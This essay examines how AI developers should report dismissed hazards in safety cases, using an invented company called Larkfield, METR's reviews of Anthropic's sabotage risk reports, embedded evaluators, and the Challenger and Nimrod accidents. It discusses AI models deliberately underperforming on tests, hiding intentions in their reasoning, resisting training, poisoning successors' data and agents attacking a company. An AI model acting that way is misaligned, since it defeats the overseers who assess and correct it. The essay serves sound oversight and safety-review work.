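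The tactic exploits the sensible principle that confidence in a claim should rise as people identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it. The Software Engineering Institute (2012), an American research centre, based a method on this idea. The principle holds if the doubts are serious. But Larkfield could raise its count of doubts resolved against doubts raised from 11|12 to 99|100 by adding and resolving 88 trivial ones. These could be doubts such as the agent recommending a restaurant that has closed, and resolving them would leave the original unresolved doubt as serious as before.

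Scores can also change without any bad intent. Graydon cites an example in which two ways of dividing up the doubts about one claim gave scores of 1|2 and 3|4, although the evidence was the same and one doubt remained in both. The measure's proponents knew that doubts differ in importance, and they expected developers not to take credit for eliminating trivial ones, just as developers would not list trivial hazards to make a safety case look stronger. It is reasonable to expect this of an honest engineer checking her own work, but a regulator cannot rely on it.

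Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, show how much the number of hazards can affect a calculation. They examined 12 methods of computing confidence in a safety case and found cases where 9 of them gave implausible results. One method combines the analyst's ratings of each piece of evidence into a score between 0 and 1 for how well the evidence supports the overall safety claim. Graydon and Holloway invented a system with 21 hazards, then undermined the evidence that engineers had eliminated one of them.

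| Version of the safety case | Hazards listed | Computed support for the safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable evidence on every hazard | 21 | 0.801 |
| Bad evidence on one hazard | 21 | 0.765 |
| The same bad evidence, with 19 of the other hazards merged into one | 3 | 0.079 |

The method would accept the second version and reject the third, although the system and the evidence about it are identical in both. In the second version, the many hazards with good evidence outweigh the one with bad evidence. An author could therefore make a failing case pass by splitting one hazard into 19. This flaw in the formula does not establish that a human reader would make the same mistake.

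The simplest defence, which proponents of the counting measure also recommend, is to ignore the count and look at what remains unresolved. A stricter defence comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose work inspired the measure. Cohen put tests in order, starting with the one most likely to prove a claim false, and each later test included all the earlier ones. A claim's grade was the last test it passed, so passing easy tests after failing a hard one did not raise its grade. If Larkfield ranked its doubts this way and put deliberate underperformance first, it would get no credit for resolving the other 11 unless it resolved that one. Agreeing on the order would be difficult, since Larkfield could put its weakest doubt first.

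Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, software that extracts defeaters from logs and records of past failures, and third-party assessment. These measures, along with the severity and rationale entries on their cards, would make padding easier to spot. The objection about padding therefore applies to badly made lists. Short reports are more vulnerable to omission, the other form of defeater hacking. The one serious doubt can be left out of a two-page report without arousing suspicion, because readers expect a report that short to leave things out.

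### Staff may stop writing doubts down

A Larkfield engineer who disagrees with the decision to screen out hazard 6 might write in a private log, "The model probably knows enough to help with a radiological device, and we have not tested it." If she expects journalists or a customer's lawyers to read the entry, she may write "negligible", mention her doubt only in conversation, or keep it to herself. The published list would then be longer than a verdict-only report but less honest than the private log it replaced.

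Aviation has rules to prevent this. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which governs accident investigations, protects records such as witness statements and cockpit recordings. The annex warns that people may become reluctant to cooperate with investigators if others can use those records in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings. In the United States, pilots and other aviation staff can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has run the system since 1976. A federal regulation bars the Federal Aviation Administration from using those reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A separate federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages.

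These rules show that aviation authorities took the loss of candour seriously enough to accept having less evidence for prosecutions and lawsuits, but they do not show how much candour would be lost if a hazard log were published. Comparing published safety cases with private ones to find out would be hard because, as Graydon and Holloway point out, safety arguments are generally confidential.

Aviation also offers a partial solution. Annex 13 requires states to publish the final accident report, but lets them include protected records only when they are relevant to the analysis. Larkfield could similarly publish each hazard, the reason for dismissing it and the test results, while keeping names, drafts and meeting notes private. Its engineer could then disagree in writing without being publicly named.

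That would protect the engineer better than the company. If Larkfield reports that ten of 1,000 test attacks got past the approval step, a customer whose documents leak can use the figure to argue that the company knew about the risk. A short report might not prevent this, since courts in many countries can order a company to hand over internal documents. Larkfield could remove the risk only by no longer keeping the log, and then its own staff could not check old decisions either.

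Legal risk can also make documents longer. The Hazards Forum reports that when an operator asks for clarification, regulators sometimes say that the question would have to go to court, and that the operator alone bears the consequences of a wrong guess. This gives operators a reason to record every precaution they took, as well as a reason to keep doubts out of writing.

Of the five objections, this one is the hardest to answer by improving the list, because clearer and more specific entries help a hostile lawyer as well as an auditor.

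### The record takes expert time

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the review that appears in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the work diverted resources from managing safety, and that consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) told the UK government that nuclear regulation had led to huge delays and ballooning costs, "often for marginal benefit". The taskforce was judging the whole regulatory system, so its finding is weak evidence of what it costs to list dismissed hazards.

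Any one entry may take little work, but there can be a very large number of entries. One method that Graydon and Holloway examined requires at least 51 diagram elements for each piece of evidence in a safety case. They note that a full-sized case might cite thousands of pieces of evidence. For 1,000 pieces, the analyst would need at least 51,000 elements.

Listing dismissed hazards should take much less time. Suppose an expert needs two hours to write and check each entry. Larkfield's nine entries would take 18 hours, which is hard to object to for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. A company with 900 dismissed hazards would need 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work, plus more time whenever a new model made it recheck the entries. Few experts can judge whether a model is underperforming on purpose, and writing up trivial hazards leaves them less time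 to test for serious ones.

Some of this work is needed whether or not anyone outside sees the result. If Larkfield already keeps a good log, publishing the reasons adds editing and legal review but little new analysis. If its log is poor, most of the extra work is work it should have done anyway. To limit the work, Gohar and colleagues want authors to document the critical information without trying to be exhaustive, and suggest software could fill in routine fields such as dates and identifiers.

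The extra work is a reason not to list dismissed hazards, but authors can limit it by matching the length of each entry to the severity of the hazard. It is unclear whether the remaining work is worthwhile, partly because it is unclear how well safety cases work in general. *Safety Cases* asks which research methods could even produce evidence of how effective and efficient safety cases are.

### A two-page report on Larkfield

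A good two-page report would say that the risk of severe harm is very low and explain why. The first page would define severe harm, describe the system and explain the tests for hazards 1 and 2. The second would cover hazard 3 and then hazard 12, since the findings on hazards 1, 2 and 3 all depend on it. The report might end, "We examined eight other hazards and judged that none of them affects this conclusion. Details are in the hazard log."

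A careful reader could still find some mistakes. The errors below are invented, and the reader has no access to the log.

| Error in Larkfield's reasoning | Could a reader of the two pages catch it? |
|---|---|
| The hacking test for hazard 2 gave the model no human accomplice | Yes, if the report describes the test |
| The training experiment for hazard 12 would miss a model that can resist training | Yes, if the report describes the experiment |
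| Nobody considered that the agent might spend a user's money | No. The reader may think of it, but cannot tell whether Larkfield did |
| The estimate for hazard 6 is ten times too low | No |
| Hazards 6, 7 and 8 together could use up almost a third of the allowed probability | No |
| The approval step for hazard 11 does not cover posts on websites | No |

Supporters of short reports can fairly reply to the last row that the report was never meant to cover every way the product could fail. If the agent sends one user's insurance documents to a stranger, the user has a real complaint, but the harm is not severe and the verdict would still hold.

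They have no such answer for hazard 6. Larkfield left it out because it thought the probability negligible. But a radiological device could cause severe harm, so a large enough error in that estimate would change the verdict, and a reader would want to check it. If authors choose the "main reasons" by their own estimates of probability, a short report will omit the dismissals that would matter most if they were wrong.

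Larkfield could instead include every dismissed hazard that would cause severe harm if the dismissal were wrong. That rule would include hazard 5 (someone steals the model), hazard 6 and hazard 7 (many agents disrupt a market), along with hazard 12. It would leave out emotional dependence, deleted data, leaked personal data and hidden instructions. It would probably leave out hazard 8 too, unless the employee's passwords give access to something important. The report would need three more short paragraphs but might still fit on two pages, and a reader could then question the estimate for hazard 6.

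## The view that reviewers should see everything and the public a summary

A reader can question Larkfield's estimate for hazard 6 only if Larkfield explains it, and the explanation may be dangerous to publish. Suppose Larkfield called the hazard negligible because its model always gives bad advice about one stage of building a radiological device. If Larkfield published that reason, anyone trying to build such a device would learn which advice to look for elsewhere.

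On the third view, Larkfield would show its full hazard log to a trusted outside reviewer and publish a summary. The reviewer would state publicly that the summary is fair. This way, someone outside the company would check the reason for dismissing hazard 6 without the public reading it.

### Reasons that are dangerous or costly to publish

Some reasons for dismissing a hazard reveal how a developer trained its model. Larkfield dismissed hazard 12 (the model underperforms on purpose) after training a copy of the model intensively on the test tasks. A convincing account of that experiment would describe the training method and how much computing power it took, and rival companies could use that information.

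In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic gives two reasons for removing text from the public version. Either the text would increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

Larkfield has a stronger case for withholding details about weapons than for withholding trade secrets. Leaving out a detail about weapons protects the public, including the readers who lose the information, while leaving out a trade secret protects Larkfield to its readers' disadvantage. Trade secrets also lose their value as rivals catch up, but a detail about weapons can stay dangerous for decades.

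Larkfield seldom needs to withhold a whole entry on either ground. For hazard 11, it can report that the approval step stopped 990 of 1,000 attacks and withhold the wording of the ten that succeeded. For hazard 5, in which someone steals the model, it can say that another team is responsible for preventing theft without describing the security measures. Hazard 6 is harder because the reason for dismissing it is itself dangerous to publish.

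### METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how this can work in practice. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In the report it reviewed, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report examined nine risk pathways, or sequences of steps by which a system could contribute to a harmful outcome, such as a model poisoning the data used to train its successors.

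In August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft, with the proposed redactions and their replacement text. The team also received a draft critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. METR's team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

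Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed that the marks were accurate. Without that confirmation, readers could not have ruled out unmarked changes elsewhere.

A reviewer who sees the full text can still miss facts that nobody wrote down. METR therefore sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which its assessment was likely to depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. The assumptions included the following:

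- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities under review.
- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training.
- Nobody had directly trained the model's written reasoning to look acceptable to humans.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential to the assessment.

The last item makes omissions riskier for the developer. A company that hides a problem by leaving it out of a report can claim that the problem was not relevant, but if it also falsely confirms this item, it has made a false statement to its reviewer.

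METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, and arranged to interview staff who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on a whole company.

Even so, the checklist led to a correction. Anthropic first said that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic had dismissed the concern too quickly, and the public could not have challenged it because METR was not able to publish the answers.

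### Four tests for a redaction

METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four tests, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies the same tests to the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Question | Pilot report (2025) | Opus 4.6 report (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Small amounts, on data filtering, training methods, differences between models and internal research | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
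| Justification | Are the publicly stated reasons right? | Yes | Yes, but the label "public safety" on one passage should also have mentioned operational security |
| Balance | Does the redaction balance Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency? | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Does the removed text bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | Two removals mattered to the assessment | The removed text had no large influence on the conclusions |

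Materiality is the most useful test for a member of the public, who wants to know whether the hidden text could change the verdict. In the pilot report, the material redactions concerned the possibility, which Anthropic had ruled out, that Opus 4 was dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. If it were, experience with the older model would provide little evidence about its safety. Anthropic ruled this out partly by estimating the growth in "effective compute", the computing power that would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic also redacted details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

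METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold its estimate of the growth in effective compute and some details on Opus 4.1, but asked it to summarise them. The final report says that Anthropic shared this estimate and these details with METR, so readers know what kind of evidence supported the dismissal and that a reviewer found it important, but not how large the growth was. METR could not directly verify the estimate, so its agreement that the risk was low relied in part on a figure that nobody outside Anthropic had checked.

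Four of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report protected intellectual property or other commercial information, and only one protected public safety. In this small sample, developers redact far more often for commercial reasons, which are a weaker ground for secrecy than public safety.

### Evidence that never enters the report

The four tests apply only to text that Anthropic wrote into a report and then removed. In the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, and METR did not assess whether the company should have published the answers.

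Some of those answers settled METR's doubts. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR objected that the change could not count for much as evidence until Anthropic analysed its cause. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR marked the issue as "resolved by private correspondence". Readers can see that METR raised a doubt and dismissed it, but not why, and nobody has judged whether the reason needed to be secret.

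METR handled another private answer better. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the training environments and that Anthropic had done a basic human review of those. A reader can form an opinion of that answer without learning anything about the tasks.

The gap was wider in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic submitted no redactions for comment, but the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A developer could therefore avoid the redaction tests by writing a summary from the start.

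A reviewer with the underlying evidence can still catch an unfair summary. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none believed it met the threshold. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, objected to the wording, and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR also said the evidence in the section did not establish its conclusion, though METR agreed with it for other reasons.

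The 2026 reviews kept the four tests and again found the redactions acceptable. They also showed how much evidence the tests do not cover.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers who have to restrict information say that additional evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, give trusted reviewers controlled access to it. The more serious the decision that depends on the case, the more access reviewers should have. Larkfield could follow this recommendation for hazard 6 by printing, "We have test results that we cannot publish. The dismissal depends entirely on them, and our reviewer has seen them."

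Reviewers can be open about the limits of their reviews in the same way. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI did not share its risk thresholds or the reasoning behind them. METR reported this and rated its recommendation for clear risk criteria as partially addressed.

Controlled access also means that fewer people look for mistakes. Outsiders repaired the argument about strangelets because physicists had published it. Suppose a dedicated reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting a particular flaw, and an outside expert who reads the published reason has a 5% chance. If they all work independently, twenty outside experts would have a 64% chance of finding the flaw between them, and two dedicated reviewers would have a 75% chance. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer who withholds a reason should show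 it to more than one reviewer. Barrett and colleagues also see substantial value in some form of open review, even when parts of the evidence must stay confidential.

### Whether the public can trust the reviewer

When a reason is withheld, the public must rely on the person who checked it. This reliance became a practical issue in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

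#### Who pays

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wanted evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings.

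Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. An evaluator in that position could lose far more than one contract by publishing an unwelcome finding.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has other ties to them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, one of the designers of Assurance 2.0, told NPR that reviewers with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies they review. If he is right, the public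 is unlikely to get expert reviewers with no ties, and should at least be told what the ties are.

#### Who grants access

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first four embedded assessors, the AI safety organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed arrangement, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models undermine human control.

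Critics replied that this was much less than Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, added that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

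These limits matter a great deal for dismissed hazards. The Larkfield engineer who doubts the decision on hazard 6 may keep that doubt out of the log. A reviewer who reads only the log will find that it matches the summary and attest that the summary is fair. To discover the doubt, the reviewer would have to read staff messages or talk to the engineer, who would have to feel free to answer.

Firings at OpenAI may have made employees there more cautious. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company fired three employees in October. Two said they believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the employees had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and disputed one man's claim that colleagues were now afraid to speak.

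Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. The magazine has a conflict of interest, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms come from Apollo's announcement. The first two grounds closely resemble Anthropic's reasons for redacting public text. Here they would also keep information from the reviewer, and a reviewer cannot attest that a summary fairly represents evidence it has not seen.

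Time also limits reviewers' access. The non-profit SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four, NPR reports. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators, and four is too few to check many dismissed hazards.

#### Who controls publication

A non-disclosure agreement required METR to get Anthropic's approval before publishing its reviews. Anthropic made no changes to the pilot review. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model was trained. METR hopes to limit such rights to redactions in future. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which is a safeguard because outsiders would notice if the review never appeared.

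*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which protects the reviewer in a different way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

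With these rights, Apollo could tell the public that a summary is incomplete even when it cannot say what is missing, but not if the summary omits a doubt that Apollo was never told about. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, so even frank reports from every assessor would leave much of the company's decision-making unreviewed.

### What a public entry for a withheld hazard could contain

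If Larkfield withholds the reason for dismissing hazard 6, it can still publish an entry for the hazard. At a minimum, readers need to know the category of hazard, the kind of dismissal, who checked the dismissal and when someone will review it again. The entry below also includes the controlled-disclosure statement and a permanent number.

| Part of the entry | What Larkfield could print (invented) |
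|---|---|
| Number | LK-06 |
| Category | Weapons |
| Kind of dismissal | Screened out as negligible |
| What is withheld, and why | The reason and the test results, for public safety |
| Role of the withheld evidence | The dismissal depends entirely on it |
| Who checked it | Two outside reviewers read the full entry and the raw results. Both agreed with the dismissal. Larkfield paid one of them. |
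| Next examination | In six months, or before release of a more capable model if that comes first |

The number lets readers notice if the entry disappears from the next report. The category should be as specific as safety allows. The label "radiological device" would probably be safe to publish, since the danger is well known, but an attack method that nobody has described publicly would need a broader label.

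A report should name the reviewers beside each entry because a review may cover only part of the report. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report but not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. A reader who saw only "reviewed by METR" on the cover could easily assume that METR had reviewed those sections too.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic reached those February findings without considering the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on its models. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". A re-examination date alone would not have revealed the missing platforms, but an entry that read "closed: filters in place" would have given whoever rechecked it a reason to ask whether the filters were running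 everywhere.

A decision to keep a reason secret also needs a date for reconsidering it. METR notes that some time after it asked about training pressure on the chain of thought, Anthropic published information about how it had handled that pressure in Opus 4 and two later models. Larkfield's account of its training experiment for hazard 12 might become safe to publish within a year. The reason for dismissing hazard 6 might never become safe to publish, in which case a new reviewer would need to check its entry from time to time.

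Larkfield could also publish the combined probability of all the hazards whose reasons for dismissal it withholds. This would show readers how much of the allowed risk they were taking on trust, without revealing why any single hazard was dismissed.

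## Whether readers notice what is left out and how they judge what is listed

Readers of Larkfield's two-page report have to notice for themselves that it doesn't mention the agent spending a user's money. With a full list of dismissed hazards, they would instead have to judge nine short reasons on subjects most of them know little about. Experiments and accident inquiries give some idea of how well people do each task.

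### Fault trees with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when part of a tree is missing.

Their tree covered the reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". One group of students saw the whole tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch they could see. The instructions for all three groups included a warning that the branches probably did not cover every possibility.

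Students who noticed that causes were missing should have added the share of those causes to "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems, a total of 46.8%. A group whose tree omitted the first three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but it attributed 14%.

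*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports these results, along with a repeat of the study on professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The last column of the table follows from the paper's figures.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had allowed for the gap | Part of the missing share they moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
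| 93 students | None | 7.8% | | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gap as the students. The last column shows a larger difference, with mechanics moving 41% of the missing share and students with the same tree moving 16%, although the groups of mechanics were very small. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not allow fully for what was missing. An outside reviewer will probably judge a short safety report more accurately than a board member does, but still underestimate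 the hazards it omits.

In a second experiment, people shown a tree with missing branches also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. If the same is true of safety reports, leaving hazards out makes the whole system look safer, even to someone who knows the report is a summary.

The experiments show that people's estimates depend on the diagram, but not which estimates were closer to the truth, because the "correct" shares came from other students' guesses rather than repair records. The full tree may have made people think too much about mischief.

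A low figure for "all other problems" could also be a sensible guess, because someone who trusts the person who drew the tree may assume that it includes all the common causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, called this explanation credibility and tried to separate it from availability and ambiguity. Availability means that people give too little weight to causes that do not come to mind. Ambiguity could arise if people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. They varied how believable the cover story was, and separately observed which causes people could think of.

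These explanations call for different remedies. If readers overlook hazards because they cannot think of them, Larkfield has to name the hazards. If readers assume that a respectable company would have included anything important, a frank statement of what the report omits might be enough.

Larkfield's two-page report covers four of the 12 hazards (1, 2, 3 and 12) and ends by saying that the company examined the other eight. Its readers therefore know how many hazards are missing, while the students were told only that there were gaps. Knowing the number still does not help a reader think of a radiological device. Students also know a fair amount about why cars fail to start. Most readers of an AI safety case have no such experience to draw on, so they may well be worse at noticing what is missing.

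### What the officials who launched Challenger had not heard

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had a rubber seal called an O-ring, with a second O-ring behind it as a backup.

The day before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, argued that the O-rings that sealed the booster joints might not work in the cold. They later gave detailed evidence to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that a cold O-ring is hard, so using it to close a gap is like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The first ring would take longer to seal after ignition. Tests suggested that the backup ring could hold for roughly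 the first 0.17 seconds but became less reliable after that as the joint opened.

The engineers' main evidence came from a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any launch until then. Gas had blown past the first seals and blackened the grease along an arc of up to 110 degrees of the joint's circumference. The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C). But a flight at 75°F (24°C) had also left some soot behind a seal, and Boisjoly admitted that he had no data to quantify his concern.

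At a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. Larry Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, objected to adding a temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule.

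Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately but took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. A senior vice president then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation.

#### What the final recommendation said

Thiokol's signed recommendation mentioned the hazard. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Overruling of Engineers for Shuttle Probed*, it stated that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on any previous mission and described the temperature data as "not conclusive". The managers' agreed reasons for going ahead were that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far and that the backup ring was in position to seal if the first one failed.

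Cold O-rings were therefore a dismissed hazard with a written reason, but the people who read that reason knew too little about the disagreement behind it. William Lucas, Marshall's director, saw the document at about 5 a.m. on launch day. He knew that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, but his staff told him that everyone now agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

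Several more senior people involved in the launch decision had not heard of the objections. They included Jesse Moore, who ran NASA's space flight programme, Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Gene Thomas, the launch director. Mulloy had telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 the night before to warn that rough seas might delay the booster recovery ships and that NASA could lose some parachutes. But he did not mention the seals, and later explained that his level of management had resolved the issue and that the launch broke no temperature rule.

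Thomas told the inquiry that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also considered it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. After a fatal accident, officials have an obvious reason to say they would not have launched. The evidence that they did not know about the dispute is stronger than the evidence that knowing would have stopped them.

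#### How the seals disappeared from the paperwork

NASA had been receiving less and less information about the seals for about a year. The Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*, a Thiokol engineer's first-person account, reproduces a summary from an early 1985 review. The summary stated that low temperature had made gas leakage more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, and then concluded, "Condition is acceptable."

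Aldrich later traced what had reached his office. An earlier review had given figures for the erosion of the O-rings, and the review in early 1985 referred back to them. Later reviews mentioned only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. NASA also had a log for anomalies, which should have brought each case to Aldrich's attention, but the booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody entered it.

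In July 1985, after finding damage to a backup O-ring, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and Moore, Aldrich and Thomas did not know that it existed. The readiness documents for Challenger were several inches thick but did not mention the seals.

An entry that gives only a decision is easy to copy from one review to the next. If the early 1985 entry had included a condition for reopening it, such as "do not launch below 53°F without a new test", the forecast would have triggered a review automatically. Thomas told the inquiry that he would have expected such a limit in the official launch criteria.

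### Hazards that nobody had resolved on the Nimrod

Thiokol's managers considered the danger from cold and rejected it, whereas nobody finished assessing the danger that led to the 2006 fire on a Nimrod aircraft. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had leaked onto an exposed, very hot pipe and ignited.

BAE Systems had identified this hazard while preparing the aircraft's safety case and recorded it as H73. According to the executive summary of the Nimrod Review, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlap because a hazard could have both labels, as H73 did. For many of the open hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work.

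In 2004, BAE Systems held meetings to hand over the work to the military's Nimrod project team and to QinetiQ, a defence technology company. It gave them the impression that the task was complete and they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately concealed how many hazards remained open or unclassified. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE Systems apologises and accepts full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures.

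A rule that developers must list every dismissed hazard would not have revealed H73, because nobody had dismissed it. Larkfield could exploit the same gap by leaving hazard 6 open instead of calling it negligible. It would then have nothing to report, though it would know less about the danger than before.

| Concern | What staff had decided | What people higher up or outside learned | What they needed |
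|---|---|---|---|
| Cold O-rings on the eve of Challenger's launch | To accept the risk, with a written reason | The top launch officials learned nothing | The reason, and the engineers' objections to it |
| O-ring erosion on earlier flights | That it was acceptable and not an anomaly | That it had happened again and was not a concern | The measurements, and a log that included it |
| Fire hazard H73 on the Nimrod | Nothing | That the safety work was complete | The number of unresolved hazards, and what they were |

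Larkfield could close this gap with one line at the top of its list, such as "12 hazards identified, 3 analysed in full, 9 dismissed, none open." A dishonest company could still print false numbers, but a customer can check them against the hazard log. It is much harder to prove that someone gave a misleading impression in a meeting.

### Whether a list of hazards reassures or alarms

In the car experiments, people who saw more possible causes of failure thought failure was more likely. This suggests that a long list of hazards could make readers trust a safety case less, although people who prefer short reports worry that it will make readers trust the case too much.

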